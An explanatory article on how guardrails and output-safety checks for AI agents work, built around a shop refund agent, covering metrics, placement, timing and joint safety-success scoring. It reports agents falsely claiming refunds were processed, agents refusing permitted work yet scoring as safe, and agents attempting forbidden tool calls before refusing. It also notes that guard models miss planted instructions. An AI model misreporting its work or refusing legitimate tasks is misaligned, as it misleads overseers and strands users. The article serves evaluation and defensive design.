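# Output-Safety Checks and Input Guardrails for AI Agents, and Why They Are Scored Separately from Task Success

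## What each check measures

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps by calling tools, such as a browser, a database or a payment system. The software around the model, its harness, executes those calls and gives the model its memory, permissions and instructions. Most safety checks on agents are part of the harness. A guardrail is a check that runs while the agent is in use and can block, change or hold a message or an action. An input guardrail checks the user's message before or while the agent acts on it. An output-safety check tests whether something the agent says or does is harmful or breaks a stated policy.

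Task success is a separate measure, and means that the required end state or deliverable, such as a valid booking or a finished report, exists when the run is over. Response quality is also separate, and measures how clear, relevant and well written the agent's answer is, based on its text. All of these can be reported as pass or fail. Microsoft's *Agent evaluators*, the documentation of a commercial scoring service, lists nine measures of an agent's run, all reported this way. To interpret a row of passes, a reader has to know what each one measured and on what evidence.

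### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop has a customer-service agent that handles refunds. Its set-up can follow *τ-bench* (2024), a popular test in which agents serve simulated customers. The retail part of the test has databases of users, products and orders, and tools for finding a customer by email address, looking up an order and handing the conversation to a human. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that agents in this test must also follow explicit rules such as refund policies. The shop's agent has four tools, which find the customer, read an order, issue a refund and call in a human colleague. The shop's written policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, or later if the item arrived damaged. Refunds go back to the card used for payment, and any refund over $200 needs a person's approval.

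A customer writes that the kettle in order 5512 arrived last week with a cracked lid, gives an email address, and asks for the $48 back on the same card.

The input guardrail receives the message first. It has only the customer's words, not the order database, so it checks only whether the agent should take up the message. *Designing Realtime Guardrails*, a guide from Arize, which makes monitoring software for AI applications, gives such a check four possible verdicts: pass, block, redact (remove part of the text and continue) and escalate (send a doubtful case to a slower, more careful check). The guide's worked example is also a support assistant, and its filter removes email addresses from incoming messages. The refund agent needs those addresses to find customers, so the shop redacts only card numbers. The guardrail passes the kettle message.

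The model now receives the message with its instructions and the refund policy, and it proposes a tool call to read order 5512. A tool-call guardrail can inspect that call before the harness executes it. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that takes as input the user's request, the history of the run so far, the proposed call and the tool's description, if there is one. The check rates executing the call as safe, controversial or unsafe. Reading an order for the person who placed it is safe. The record that comes back can also be checked, since text from a tool may contain instructions that an outsider planted for the model to follow.

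The model then proposes a call to refund $48.00 on order 5512 to the original card. The customer asked for a refund, the amount equals the order price, the delivery date falls within the 30-day window, and the amount is below the approval limit, so the check allows the call and the refund goes through. If the model had written $480, the check would have held the call for a person to review.

Last, the model drafts a reply saying that the refund is on its way and when it should arrive. Before the customer sees the draft, the output-safety check scans it for harmful content, another customer's details, the agent's confidential instructions, and promises that the policy forbids. The draft contains none of these, so the reply goes out.

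Products check an agent's run at different points. Microsoft's guardrails for agents offer four (user input, tool call, tool response and final output), and they scan a tool call only if the developer has set up a control for it. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, presented in June 2026 as an open standard, has eight points, from the agent's start-up to its shutdown. Its verdicts are "allow", "warn", "deny" and "escalate".

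### Guardrails act, evaluators score

All of these checks ran while the customer waited. An evaluator is a procedure that scores recorded runs afterwards and blocks nothing. Arize makes the same distinction. A guardrail sits in the path of the request and delays every call, so it should be lightweight, while an evaluator can run more slowly to assess qualities like tone and helpfulness. For the kettle refund, one evaluator might be a short program that compares the shop's records with the state they should be in, and another might be an LLM judge, a language model that scores the run against written criteria.

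Evaluators with similar names can measure different things. Microsoft defines Task Completion as whether the agent finished the requested task with a usable deliverable that meets all of the user's requirements. Task Adherence measures whether the agent kept to its rules, procedures and policy constraints. Intent Resolution measures whether the agent understood what the user wanted. The judge scores this from 1 to 5, and the software converts the score to a pass or fail using a threshold. In the documentation's example the threshold is 3, so scores of 4 and 5 both pass and the pass rate does not distinguish between them.

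The same rubric can be used to block an action during a run and to score it afterward. Microsoft also sells Task Adherence as a live check of whether an agent's action fits the user's request, and says it built this version on its after-the-run evaluators. In Microsoft's example, a customer asks how much mobile data they have used this month, and the assistant plans a tool call that would change their data plan. The check flags the mismatch and gives a reason, and the harness can then block the call or refer it to a person.

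*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains one small model to serve as both evaluator and guardrail. The model accepts either a finished run or a run in progress plus the next proposed call. When it checks a proposed call, it can't see what happens afterward. If the refund agent pays out twice for the same kettle, the first payment looks fine when it is proposed, so a guardrail can catch the duplicate only when the agent proposes the second. An evaluator has the whole record and can mark the run as bad whichever payment was the mistake.

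*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports an experiment that uses the same fixed rules to score agents and to block their tool calls. The rules define forbidden calls in six regulated fields, such as finance and pharmaceuticals. In one mode they only log violations, and in the other they block the calls. Scoring happens before any blocking, so in both modes the score counts what the agent tried to do, and a successful block does not make the agent look safer. As with any rubric shared by a check and a guardrail, a harmful call that the rules fail to recognise is neither blocked nor counted in the score.

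Evaluators can also score the guardrails themselves. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* describes 215 test conversations, each with an expected response, and an LLM judge that measures how often a chatbot's behaviour matches (the compliance rate). For some conversations the expected response is a refusal, so a chatbot can get a high compliance rate partly by refusing requests. The rate doesn't measure how many users got the help they wanted.

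### How a guard model decides

Some guardrails are plain rules, such as a pattern that recognises card numbers. When the verdict depends on meaning, developers use a guard model, a classifier that decides whether text is safe and is often a small language model. Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023, established this approach. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a prompt template with four parts: a numbered list of harm categories, with a description of what is and is not acceptable in each; a statement of whether to judge the user's words or the agent's; the conversation; and the required format of the answer.

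The guardrail's answer starts with a single token, either "safe" or "unsafe", and an unsafe verdict also lists the numbers of the categories that the text violates. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of "unsafe" in that first position can serve as a score between 0 and 1. The developer chooses a threshold t, and the guardrail blocks when the score is t or higher. Lowering t from 0.5 to 0.2 catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones. The right threshold depends on whether it is worse to miss a harmful message or block a harmless one.

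Other products have the same setting under a different name. OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts* documents a check on whether a message falls within a business's scope. The guard model returns a flag and a confidence score, and in the example configuration the check stops a message only if the confidence is at least 0.7. Microsoft grades violent or hateful content by severity. A control set to "Low" flags content of low severity and everything worse, so this setting stops the most content.

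The category list determines what a guard model's verdict covers. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran in partnership with NVIDIA, includes the prompts it used. NVIDIA's template has 23 categories, among them violence, malware, privacy, and fraud or deception. A polite request to refund an undamaged kettle on day 45 falls into none of them, although the shop's policy allows refunds only within 30 days. A guard model using this template would correctly return "safe", but that verdict would not tell the shop whether the request complied with its refund policy.

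For rules of that sort, the developer can supply a policy at run time. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a guard model that takes a written policy and the content to judge, and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. Traditional classifiers learn from thousands of labelled examples and never receive the policy itself, so they have to be retrained when the policy changes. With the guard model, the shop can edit the written policy instead. OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power.

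Guard models may not follow a supplied policy exactly. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten leading general-purpose language models and five policy-configurable guard models on policies of this kind and found them far from reliable, especially where one rule depends on another or where the policy defines a new concept. Refund policies contain many such dependencies. For example, the shop's first rule limits refunds to 30 days unless the item arrived damaged.

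### What the checks look for

Input guardrails mostly look for four things: harmful requests, such as asking the refund agent for help with a fake damage claim; attempts to override the agent's instructions; personal data the model doesn't need; and off-topic use. Off-topic use is often harmless, but it can cost the shop money, as when a customer asks its agent for help with algebra.

Single words are poor evidence for any of these. In one of Arize's test messages, a customer asks, "Can you ignore the duplicate charge and just process one?" A filter that blocks the word "ignore", because attackers tell models to ignore their instructions, would block this customer. In the guide's layered design, the lightweight filter escalates ambiguous messages like this one to an LLM judge, so only those messages take longer.

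Output-safety checks look for harmful content, leaks of data or confidential instructions, policy breaches, and harmful actions. Artificial Analysis observes that an innocent-looking request can produce a harmful answer, so these checks are needed even with a good input guardrail. Harmful actions differ from the others because the evidence for them is in the tool calls and may not appear in the text. For this or a similar reason, Microsoft has two groups of safety evaluators. Content evaluators check for violence, sexual material, self-harm and hate, while agent evaluators check for prohibited actions and leaks of sensitive data.

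*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models that refuse harmful requests in chat make unsafe calls when they have tools. Five open-weight models received matching harmful requests, once as plain chat and again with tools available. The tool runs were scored for safety with 20 fixed rules that check the name and arguments of each call. One type of rule, for example, flags calls that lack a required approval ticket. Of the requests a model refused in chat, 10 to 52 percent led to an unsafe call when it had tools, depending on the model. The highest rate was for Qwen3-14B, and it works out to roughly 289 refusals in chat out of 384 requests, with unsafe calls on about 150 of those 289.

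Command R 7B has the lowest figure, but it looks safe because it seldom acts. It made a tool call on just 11 percent of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The size of the gap is also uncertain because all five models are modest in size or no longer new, and the harness had no planning or memory. In addition, the tool versions of the requests named specific tools, so the requests differed in wording as well as in the means of carrying them out.

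Cartagena and Teixeira examined individual runs and used larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They counted runs in which the agent refused the request in its final message after already attempting a forbidden call. Even with a system prompt instructing the model to verify authorisation before calling any tool, they found 219 such runs. That is a small share of the 17,420 runs in the whole study, but a check that reads only the final message would record all 219 as safe refusals.

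Guard models built for text can also miss unsafe tool calls when the user's request is innocent. In tests by Mou and colleagues, Qwen3Guard caught 85 percent of unsafe tool calls in one set, where the user's request was itself harmful, but under 2 percent in another, where the request was innocent and an attacker had planted instructions elsewhere.

### Four outcomes and the scores they yield

Each verdict of a check has one of four outcomes. The check can stop something unsafe, let something unsafe through (a miss), stop something safe (a false block) or let something safe through. Suppose the shop runs 1,000 labelled messages past its input guardrail, 40 of them unsafe, with these results:

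| | Guardrail blocks | Guardrail lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe messages | 36 (caught) | 4 (misses) | 40 |
| Safe messages | 48 (false blocks) | 912 (passed) | 960 |
| Total | 84 | 916 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of unsafe items that the check catches: 36 / 40, or 90 percent. Specificity is the share of safe items that it lets through: 912 / 960, or 95 percent. Precision is the share of blocks that were justified: 36 / 84, or 43 percent. F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

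F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.43 × 0.90 / (0.43 + 0.90) ≈ 0.58

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, would be 94.8 percent here. A guardrail that let everything through would score 96 percent while catching nothing harmful, so people who test guard models rarely measure accuracy alone.

Precision and F1 also depend on the share of messages that are unsafe. If the same guardrail receives 500 unsafe and 500 safe messages, with recall and specificity unchanged, it makes 450 correct blocks and 25 false ones. Precision rises to 95 percent and F1 to 0.92, though the guardrail is no better. Artificial Analysis averages F1 over three public test sets with different mixes. In one, about 7 percent of the messages are toxic, while in another, 200 of 450 are unsafe. The firm also reports recall and specificity separately, which are more useful to a shop whose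 mix of messages differs from those in the test sets.

The counts depend on what the people who labelled the items meant by unsafe. One of the sets that Mou and colleagues assembled has 731 tool calls, of which 206 are safe, 315 controversial and 210 unsafe. In their strict mode, controversial calls count as unsafe, so a guard model has 525 calls to catch. If controversial calls count as safe, it has only 210. The same guard model's recall can differ a good deal between the two.

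### Where a check sits and when it runs

A correct verdict prevents harm only if it arrives in the right place and in time. In the Agents SDK, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, a guardrail is a function that receives the input or the output and sets a flag called the tripwire, according to the documentation page *Guardrails*. When the flag is true, the software throws an error and stops the run. The condition is easy to get backwards. The page's example is meant to catch people who ask for help with maths homework, but its code sets off the tripwire when the message is not homework. Another OpenAI page, *Guardrails and human review*, has nearly the same example with the correct condition. Testing the guardrail on a few labelled messages would reveal the error.

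An input guardrail runs only if its agent is the first in the workflow, and an output guardrail only if its agent is the last. Suppose the shop splits its work among three agents: the first sorts incoming messages, the second handles refunds and the third writes the replies. Neither kind of guardrail would run on the refund agent, the only one that can move money, because it is neither first nor last.

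A tool guardrail does run there. It is attached to the refund tool and checks every call to it, before or after execution. It can allow the call, reject it with a message, or throw an error and end the run. But OpenAI applies tool guardrails to functions that the developer defines and leaves out several built-in tools, such as the one for running shell commands. For workflows in which one agent manages others, OpenAI advises, "Put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect."

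A similar gap can appear when developers attach one Microsoft guardrail to a model and another to an agent that uses the model. The agent's guardrail completely replaces the model's, so any control set only on the model no longer applies to that agent.

Recall doesn't measure whether a guardrail triggers in time to prevent harm. By default, the SDK runs an input guardrail in parallel with the model to save time. In NVIDIA's test, checks on content, jailbreaks and topic raised the average response time from 0.91 to 1.44 seconds. But OpenAI warns that in parallel mode the model may already have run tools when the guardrail triggers. Suppose the shop's guardrail needs two seconds to recognise a fraudulent message, while the agent reads the order and pays the refund in one and a half. The guardrail stops the run half a second after the payment. The fraudster gets an error instead of a reply,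 but the refund stands until someone reverses it. The shop's statistics still count the message as caught.

Setting a single option makes the input guardrail finish before the model starts, which adds a delay. Output guardrails have no equivalent option, because the tools have already run by the time there is a final reply to check. An output guardrail can block a reply to the customer but can't stop a refund that the agent has already issued.

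For the riskiest actions, OpenAI lets developers mark a tool as needing approval. When the model proposes a call to that tool, the run pauses and saves its state. After a person approves or rejects the call, the same run continues from there. The shop's $200 rule would work this way, so a person could review the actual amount and order before deciding, which no check on the opening message could do.

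### Five questions about one run

The refund agent's run thus raises five questions. Microsoft groups its evaluators in a similar way, into agent behaviour, tool use, quality and safety. The questions differ in the evidence needed to answer them.

| Question | Evidence | Usual means of answering | The kettle refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the input acceptable? | The customer's message | Input guardrail | Yes: an ordinary refund request |
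| Was the output safe? | The text of the reply | Output-safety check on text | Yes: no leak, no harmful content |
| Was the action safe? | Tool calls, their arguments and the policy | Tool-call guardrail or fixed rules | Yes: right amount, right card, within the limits |
| Was the answer well made? | The reply, set against the request | LLM judge or human reader | Yes: clear, and gives a date |
| Was the task done? | The shop's records after the run | Comparison with the required end state | Yes: one refund of $48 on order 5512 |

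None of the guardrails in the example reads the shop's records after the run, so none of them can answer the last question. Tests of task success tend to check the records but not what the agent says. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) has 507 business tasks for agents, and in 477 of them a run passes if the records are right, whatever the agent's final message tells the customer. Customer-service tests often check some of what the agent says as well. According to *Counsel* (2026), the grader in *τ-bench* compares the final database with a known goal and also looks for confirmations that the agent had to give, such as the price the customer must pay. The model solutions in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, specify both the updated records and the information the customer must receive, according to *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026). Under such grading, an agent that paid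 for the kettle but did not tell the customer a required fact would fail.

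## Why a safe and well-written system can still fail at its task

The refund agent can pass the first four of the five questions and still fail the last. It can get the kettle refund wrong in at least five ways that do not affect its safety scores, often while sending the customer a clear and courteous message.

### The guardrail blocks a harmless request

Suppose the customer adds that the cracked lid "could kill someone" when the water boils. The input guardrail classifies the message as violent and blocks it, and the shop's website shows a polite notice that it can't help with this request. The system's output and actions are safe, but the customer has no refund.

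A developer describes a similar block in *azure openai content filter 400 errors*, an undated post on Microsoft's developer site. The developer's application gives factual answers about vaccines. The question "Are vaccines safe?" went through, but a user who had heard that vaccines cause autism and asked whether this was true got an error before the model wrote anything.

False blocks already outnumbered correct ones in the shop's 1,000 labelled messages, 4 percent of which were unsafe. When harmful messages are rarer, the balance can be worse even with a more accurate guardrail. Take 10,000 messages, 1 percent of them harmful, and a guardrail with 95 percent recall that wrongly blocks 2 percent of harmless messages. It catches 95 of the 100 harmful messages and misses 5. It also blocks 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about two thirds of its 293 blocks are errors. If π is the share of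 messages that are harmful, r the recall and f the false-block rate (1 minus specificity), then:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f) = 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0198) ≈ 0.32

Catching all 100 harmful messages would raise precision only to 34 percent, while cutting the false-block rate to 0.2 percent would leave about 20 false blocks and raise precision to 83 percent. The shop might still accept frustrating 198 customers to stop 95 harmful messages, if those messages would have done enough damage.

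An agent's run also passes through many checks, and one false block can end it. If each of n checks has a false-block rate of f and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one stops a harmless run is 1 − (1 − f)^n. The kettle refund had five checks, covering the message, the two tool calls, the returned record and the reply. At a false-block rate of 2 percent, they would stop about 10 percent of harmless runs. In a longer job, 30 checks at the same rate would stop about 45 percent (1 − 0.98^30). At a rate of 0.1 percent, they would stop about 3 percent.

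Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails*, a software vendor's guide, applies the same calculation to five guards with 90 percent accuracy and gets a 41 percent block rate for legitimate traffic. The calculation assumes that each guard wrongly blocks 10 percent of that traffic. The guide recommends a combined false-block rate below 2 percent. With 30 checks, each could wrongly block only about 0.07 percent of harmless items, or roughly one in 1,500.

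Errors within a run are unlikely to be fully independent, because the checks process much of the same text. The 30 checks could stop anywhere from 2 percent of harmless runs, if they all made their mistakes on the same runs, to 60 percent, if their mistakes never coincided. The formula also assumes that a false block ends the run, but some harnesses return the rejection to the model, which can then try another way. The error rate of a single check therefore doesn't determine how many runs are stopped, so a developer has to count them.

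### Refusals and empty answers count as safe

Suppose the guardrail passes the message, but the model replies, "I'm sorry, I can't help with refunds." The reply is polite, leaks nothing, and includes no tool call to inspect. An agent that sent this reply to every customer would never break a safety rule.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal is a sound safety measure for text, because withholding a harmful text prevents the harm. It argues that refusing to act, however, strands the user, and that the safe course is usually to do the task within set limits. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) examined 40 benchmarks and found that 24 measure safety alone, so they can't distinguish a safe model from one that refuses everything. Of the rest, twelve report safety and usefulness separately, three combine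 them in a joint metric, and one tests for excessive refusal.

Zhu (2026), in *SwarmSafe-Delta*, tested teams of four agents in which the last agent could check a prerequisite and then act, act at once, or do nothing. Without the other agents' advice, the last agent broke policy in 1.0 percent of risky cases but completed only 56 percent of harmless ones. With the advice, violations rose to 21.4 percent and completions of harmless tasks to 96.5 percent. The tasks were synthetic and allowed only one action, so these rates are weak evidence about deployed agents. But comparing only violations would favor the team that left almost half of the harmless tasks undone. In a driving simulation in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), a guard model whose only response was to stop had the lowest failure rate because it ended runs before they could fail.

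Doing nothing can count as task success. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested two agents on the airline part of τ-bench. An agent that returns empty responses passed 38 percent of the tasks, while one based on GPT-4o passed 35 percent. Some of the tasks, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, are impossible by design, so the correct end state is an unchanged database, which an empty response also produces. The size of the problem depends on the task set. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that a run with no actions satisfies only 5 of the 115 retail tasks.

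A faulty grader can have the same effect on a task that does require work. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to summarise a book chapter but stopped after reading the file. The harness's validity check marked the empty submission as invalid, but the scoring code gave it full marks.

Safety judges have an equivalent shortcut, which is to answer "unsafe" every time. In the R-Judge test, models label recorded agent runs as safe or unsafe and are ranked by F1. A judge that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, the share of unsafe records, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π). Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that this comes to 0.690 on R-Judge, where 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe. Five of the 21 models they tested scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe runs from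 unsafe ones to some degree. The same shortcut scores only 0.5 on balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity.

To score a refusal properly, an evaluator has to know whether refusing was right. *MemRiskBench* (2026) counts every refusal as a failure by default, but also publishes results that count refusals as passes in two risk categories where the agent should refuse. The judge in *BLINDSPOT* (2026) checks whether the policy or a missing approval justified the refusal. By that standard, the shop's agent may refuse to accept the return of an undamaged kettle on day 45, but it fails if it refuses a cracked kettle bought last week.

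### The reply reports a refund that never happened

In the third failure, the model writes, "Your refund of $48 has been processed," without calling the refund tool. The text contains nothing harmful, and an LLM judge that scores only response quality may give it top marks. The tool-call guardrail has no refund call to inspect, so only the shop's records show that no money moved. *trajectory-judge* (2026) notes that "prose has no effect on the world, only on the customer," so the software in its test environment for refund agents ignores the text of replies.

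*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and measures it in 9,876 published τ²-bench runs by eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Advani sorted the failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message and checked 200 of the labels by hand, finding 91.5 percent correct. False successes made up 45 percent of the failures in the airline tasks and 47 percent in retail. Since most runs succeeded, false successes were about one run in ten in each domain.

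Only 3 percent of failures in the telecom tasks were false successes. The simulated customer in these tasks can check the state of the system independently, which may make a false claim harder to sustain. However, telecom is the only domain in the data where the customer can do this, and it differs from the others in other ways too.

LLM judges did badly at detecting false success in Advani's tests. The tests measured AUROC, which here is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing would score 0.5. None of the five judge models, tested with five different prompts, scored above 0.65, even when the prompt included the full task specification. Confident closing language made the judges more likely to mark a task as completed, whether or not it was. The judges included GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now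 old, so current models may do better.

More recent agents still produce good replies on failed tasks. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 555 business tasks, 402 of which include a check on what the agent tells the customer. In 650 runs, about a tenth of the runs on those 402 tasks, the agent passed that check but failed the task. In one run, the reply, the actions and their order all passed, but the agent had put through a $15.50 checkout twice. Only the check on the final records failed, because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

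Sometimes the agent can't do what the user asks. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support-desk task in which a user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, but no available tool can issue one, so a correct reply doesn't confirm the credit. In another task, a gateway blocks the agent's message to a customer, and the agent fails if it reports that it posted the message. A block can therefore lead to a false report unless the agent tells the user about it.

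### Redaction removes the order number

The shop's input guardrail removes card numbers. Suppose the shop extends it to any four-digit number, because customers often quote the last four digits of a card. "Order 5512" then reaches the model as "order REDACTED." The agent needs the number to look up the order, so it asks the customer for it. The customer sends it again, and the guardrail removes it again. Each reply is polite and the guardrail works as configured, but the agent still can't look up the order.

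The failure may not show up among the blocked messages either. For example, the documentation of TrueFoundry, which sells guardrails for AI applications, describes a filter that replaces a social security number with "REDACTED" and lets the request through, so statistics on blocked requests would not include it. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026) notes that removing personal data can destroy context a model needs.

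Whether a value is safe to pass on depends on where it is going. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) treats a value as permitted or excessive for a particular tool and purpose. On this view, order number 5512 belongs in the order lookup but not in a message to an unrelated supplier. A filter that checks only the number's format can't distinguish between these uses.

One repair is to replace each value with a labelled placeholder, such as [ORDER_1], and keep a private list of what each placeholder stands for. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes a design in which the model and the logs receive only placeholders, and the service can restore the real values afterwards. The shop's harness would put 5512 back just before it ran the lookup. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026) points out that this works only if the placeholders appear unchanged in the model's answer.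 The lookup fails if the model shortens [ORDER_1] to "order 1".

*Veil-Then-Reveal* instead uses realistic substitutes of the same type, so the text stays coherent for the model. This could create a different risk for order numbers, because the substitute might match another customer's order if the harness failed to restore the original.

### The guardrail times out

A guardrail that depends on a guard model can fail to return a verdict, for example because the model is overloaded. The developer has to decide in advance whether the system will then stop the request (fail closed) or let it through unchecked (fail open).

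Products differ in whether they fail closed or fail open when a guardrail stops working. Redpanda's gateway rejects any request whose guardrail check it cannot complete, according to *Agentic Data Plane*. TrueFoundry's Enforce setting blocks when the guardrail finds a violation or has an error. Algolia, which sells search software and tools for building agents, does the opposite so that a guardrail outage doesn't disrupt the agent. Splunk recommends failing closed for safety and failing open for the user's experience, which leaves the developer to decide which matters more for a given action.

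If the shop's system fails closed, a timeout on the first message means the customer gets no refund. If the timeout comes after the payment but before the reply, the customer gets the $48 but no message, and may write again to ask for another refund. Neither run contains an unsafe output, so both can count as safe.

Evaluators often exclude runs that fail for technical reasons from the success rate, because a server fault is not evidence about the model. If 100 of 1,000 runs time out and 810 of the other 900 succeed, the success rate is 90 percent without the timeouts and 81 percent with them, and customers experience the lower rate. Banerjee and colleagues also exclude infrastructure failures, but they publish the share of tasks that received a valid grade, so readers can detect such a gap. In their main test that share was 100 percent.

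### Two separate rates leave the joint rate open

Reporting safety and success separately would expose all five failures if the success check reads the shop's records and every run is counted. But the two rates alone don't determine how often a run is both safe and successful. For example, both agents below are safe in 60 percent of their runs and succeed in 60 percent.

| Outcome in 100 runs | Agent A | Agent B |
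|---|---|---|
| Done and safe (safe completion) | 60 | 20 |
| Safe but not done | 0 | 40 |
| Done but unsafe (unsafe completion) | 0 | 40 |
| Neither safe nor done | 40 | 0 |

Every refund that Agent A completes follows the rules. Agent B breaks a rule in two of every three refunds it completes. In general, if s is the share of safe runs and t the share of successful ones, the share of safe completions lies between two limits:

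max(0, s + t − 1) ≤ safe completions ≤ min(s, t)

If the safety rate s and the success rate t are both 0.6, the share of runs that are both safe and successful must be between 0.2 and 0.6. In 100 runs, 60 safe ones and 60 successful ones add up to 120, so at least 20 runs must be both. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.36, which is right only if safety and success are independent. The joint rate therefore has to be calculated from individual runs. *HarmonyGuard* (2025) scores each run 1 or 0 for completion and 1 or 0 for policy compliance, multiplies the two scores, and averages the products over all runs.

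The limits on the share of runs that are both safe and successful are narrower when one rate is high. If 99 percent of runs are safe and 80 percent succeed, between 79 and 80 percent must be both, so the separate rates are nearly enough to determine the joint rate. The joint count matters most for agents that often break rules or often fail.

The joint rate also lets a reader work out how many runs were safe but failed the task. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), a test of agents on aircraft emergencies, subtracts the safe-completion rate from the safety rate and calls the difference "safe but incomplete". The same subtraction works for the 165 tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench* that forbid something, such as a particular action or a change to a protected record. In 2,640 runs on these tasks, agents avoided everything forbidden 91.2 percent of the time but met all the requirements only 66.8 percent of the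 time. So 644 runs, or 24.4 percent, broke no prohibition but still failed.

### Four scoring rules

A company choosing an agent often wants one ranking, and the way it combines the scores can change which agent ranks first. Suppose the shop compares three agents. The first answers every message with an apology, the second is cautious, and the third acts quickly and often skips the policy check.

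| | Apologises only | Cautious | Hasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe runs | 100% | 98% | 70% |
| Response quality | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| Task success | 0% | 70% | 90% |
| Safe completions | 0% | 69% | 69% |
| Safety gate at 95%, then task success | 0% | 70% | Excluded |
| Equal-weight average of safety, quality and success | 65% | 84% | 85% |

The average ranks the hasty agent first, although it breaks a rule in 30 percent of its runs. It also gives the first agent (1.0 + 0.95 + 0) / 3 = 0.65, so a shop with a pass mark of 0.6 would accept an agent that has never issued a refund. Giving task success half of the total weight lowers the score to 0.49, but the agent still gets almost half marks for apologising. Averaging is a problem here because a high score on one measure offsets a low score on another, and courtesy does not make up for a missing refund.

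With a safety gate, only agents that meet a minimum safety rate are compared on task success. Here the gate excludes the hasty agent, which is the right result for a shop that considers some breaches unacceptable at any success rate. But the ranking depends on where the shop sets the minimum, and differences in safety above it don't count. An agent with 95 percent safe runs and 75 percent success would rank above the cautious one, even though it breaks rules more than twice as often.

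One way to score agents is to count only the runs that complete the task without breaking the rules. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), a test of web agents, calls this measure Completion under Policy, but it treats all other runs alike. The cautious and hasty agents tie at 69 percent, though most of the cautious agent's other runs harm nobody and most of the hasty agent's break a rule. The researchers who built HAL, an evaluation system for agents, make a similar criticism, which *Designing for Doubt* (2026) repeats. They say that graders of web agents give the same zero to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card.

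Separate reporting avoids these problems by letting readers decide how much weight to give each score. It takes more space and doesn't produce an overall winner, and without the row for safe completions, it doesn't show how often a system completes its task safely.

### Whether safety belongs inside task success

The argument for a single score starts from the premise that the shop's policy is part of the job. An agent that pays a refund on day 45 for an undamaged kettle has therefore failed at the job, rather than completed it unsafely. A correct success measure would leave no unsafe completions to count separately.

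Some tests already count safety violations as task failures. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, notes that in the airline part of τ²-bench a policy violation corrupts the final database. The run therefore fails without needing a separate safety score. Blocking forbidden calls made agents more reliable in this test, because they could try another approach instead of ending with the wrong records. The rate of succeeding on all five of five attempts, divided by the rate of succeeding on a single attempt, rose from 0.51 to 0.67. Measured this way, safety and success improve together, so a developer has no reason to trade one for the other.

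The argument holds only for rules whose violation changes the records that the grader checks. If the policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before making a change, the final database can be identical whether or not the agent asked. In the retail results in *NOMOS*, for example, some runs passed despite breaking policy rules, and the comparison between guarded and unguarded agents changed once the scoring discounted those passes.

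A better success measure could also cover the tool calls and the conversation. *CRM-Agent-Bench* does this and passes a run only if every required check passes. But even a complete merged score doesn't identify what went wrong. On the 165 tasks with prohibitions, 876 runs failed. Of those, 644 had broken no prohibition, so blocking forbidden actions could have helped with at most the other 232. A developer who knew only the 66.8 percent success rate couldn't see this and might respond with a stricter guardrail. For this reason, Banerjee and colleagues keep the result of each check and don't combine the results into an index.

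A low violation rate also needs careful interpretation. Banerjee and colleagues list three reasons an agent might not take a forbidden action: the model rejected it, the model failed to act at all, or the harness never offered the necessary tool. Only the first is evidence of the model's good judgement, and the third could stop applying as soon as someone connects another tool.

Developers also cannot infer an agent's safety from a test of its task success, or the reverse. Wang and colleagues compared models' scores on three agent-safety benchmarks with their success on τ²-bench retail tasks. After adjusting for general knowledge, they found no significant association for any of the three. With about 20 models, the comparison could reliably detect only strong correlations of about 0.62 or more, so a weaker link may exist. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

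Koch and Wellbrock (2026) argue in *Beyond Task Success* that evaluation establishes what happened, governance defines what should happen, and run-time control determines what may happen now. They warn that too much run-time control can reduce task success without adding much trust.

A joint score and separate scores are compatible and work best together. *ST-WebAgentBench* reports Completion under Policy alongside the raw completion rate and the frequency of violations in each of six areas. For the shop, the most useful record is the four counts in the table for Agents A and B, because all the safety and success rates can be calculated from them. Agent B's 40 unsafe completions are a reason to tighten the check on the refund tool. Its 40 safe failures may come from false blocks or lost order numbers, and a tighter check could add to them.

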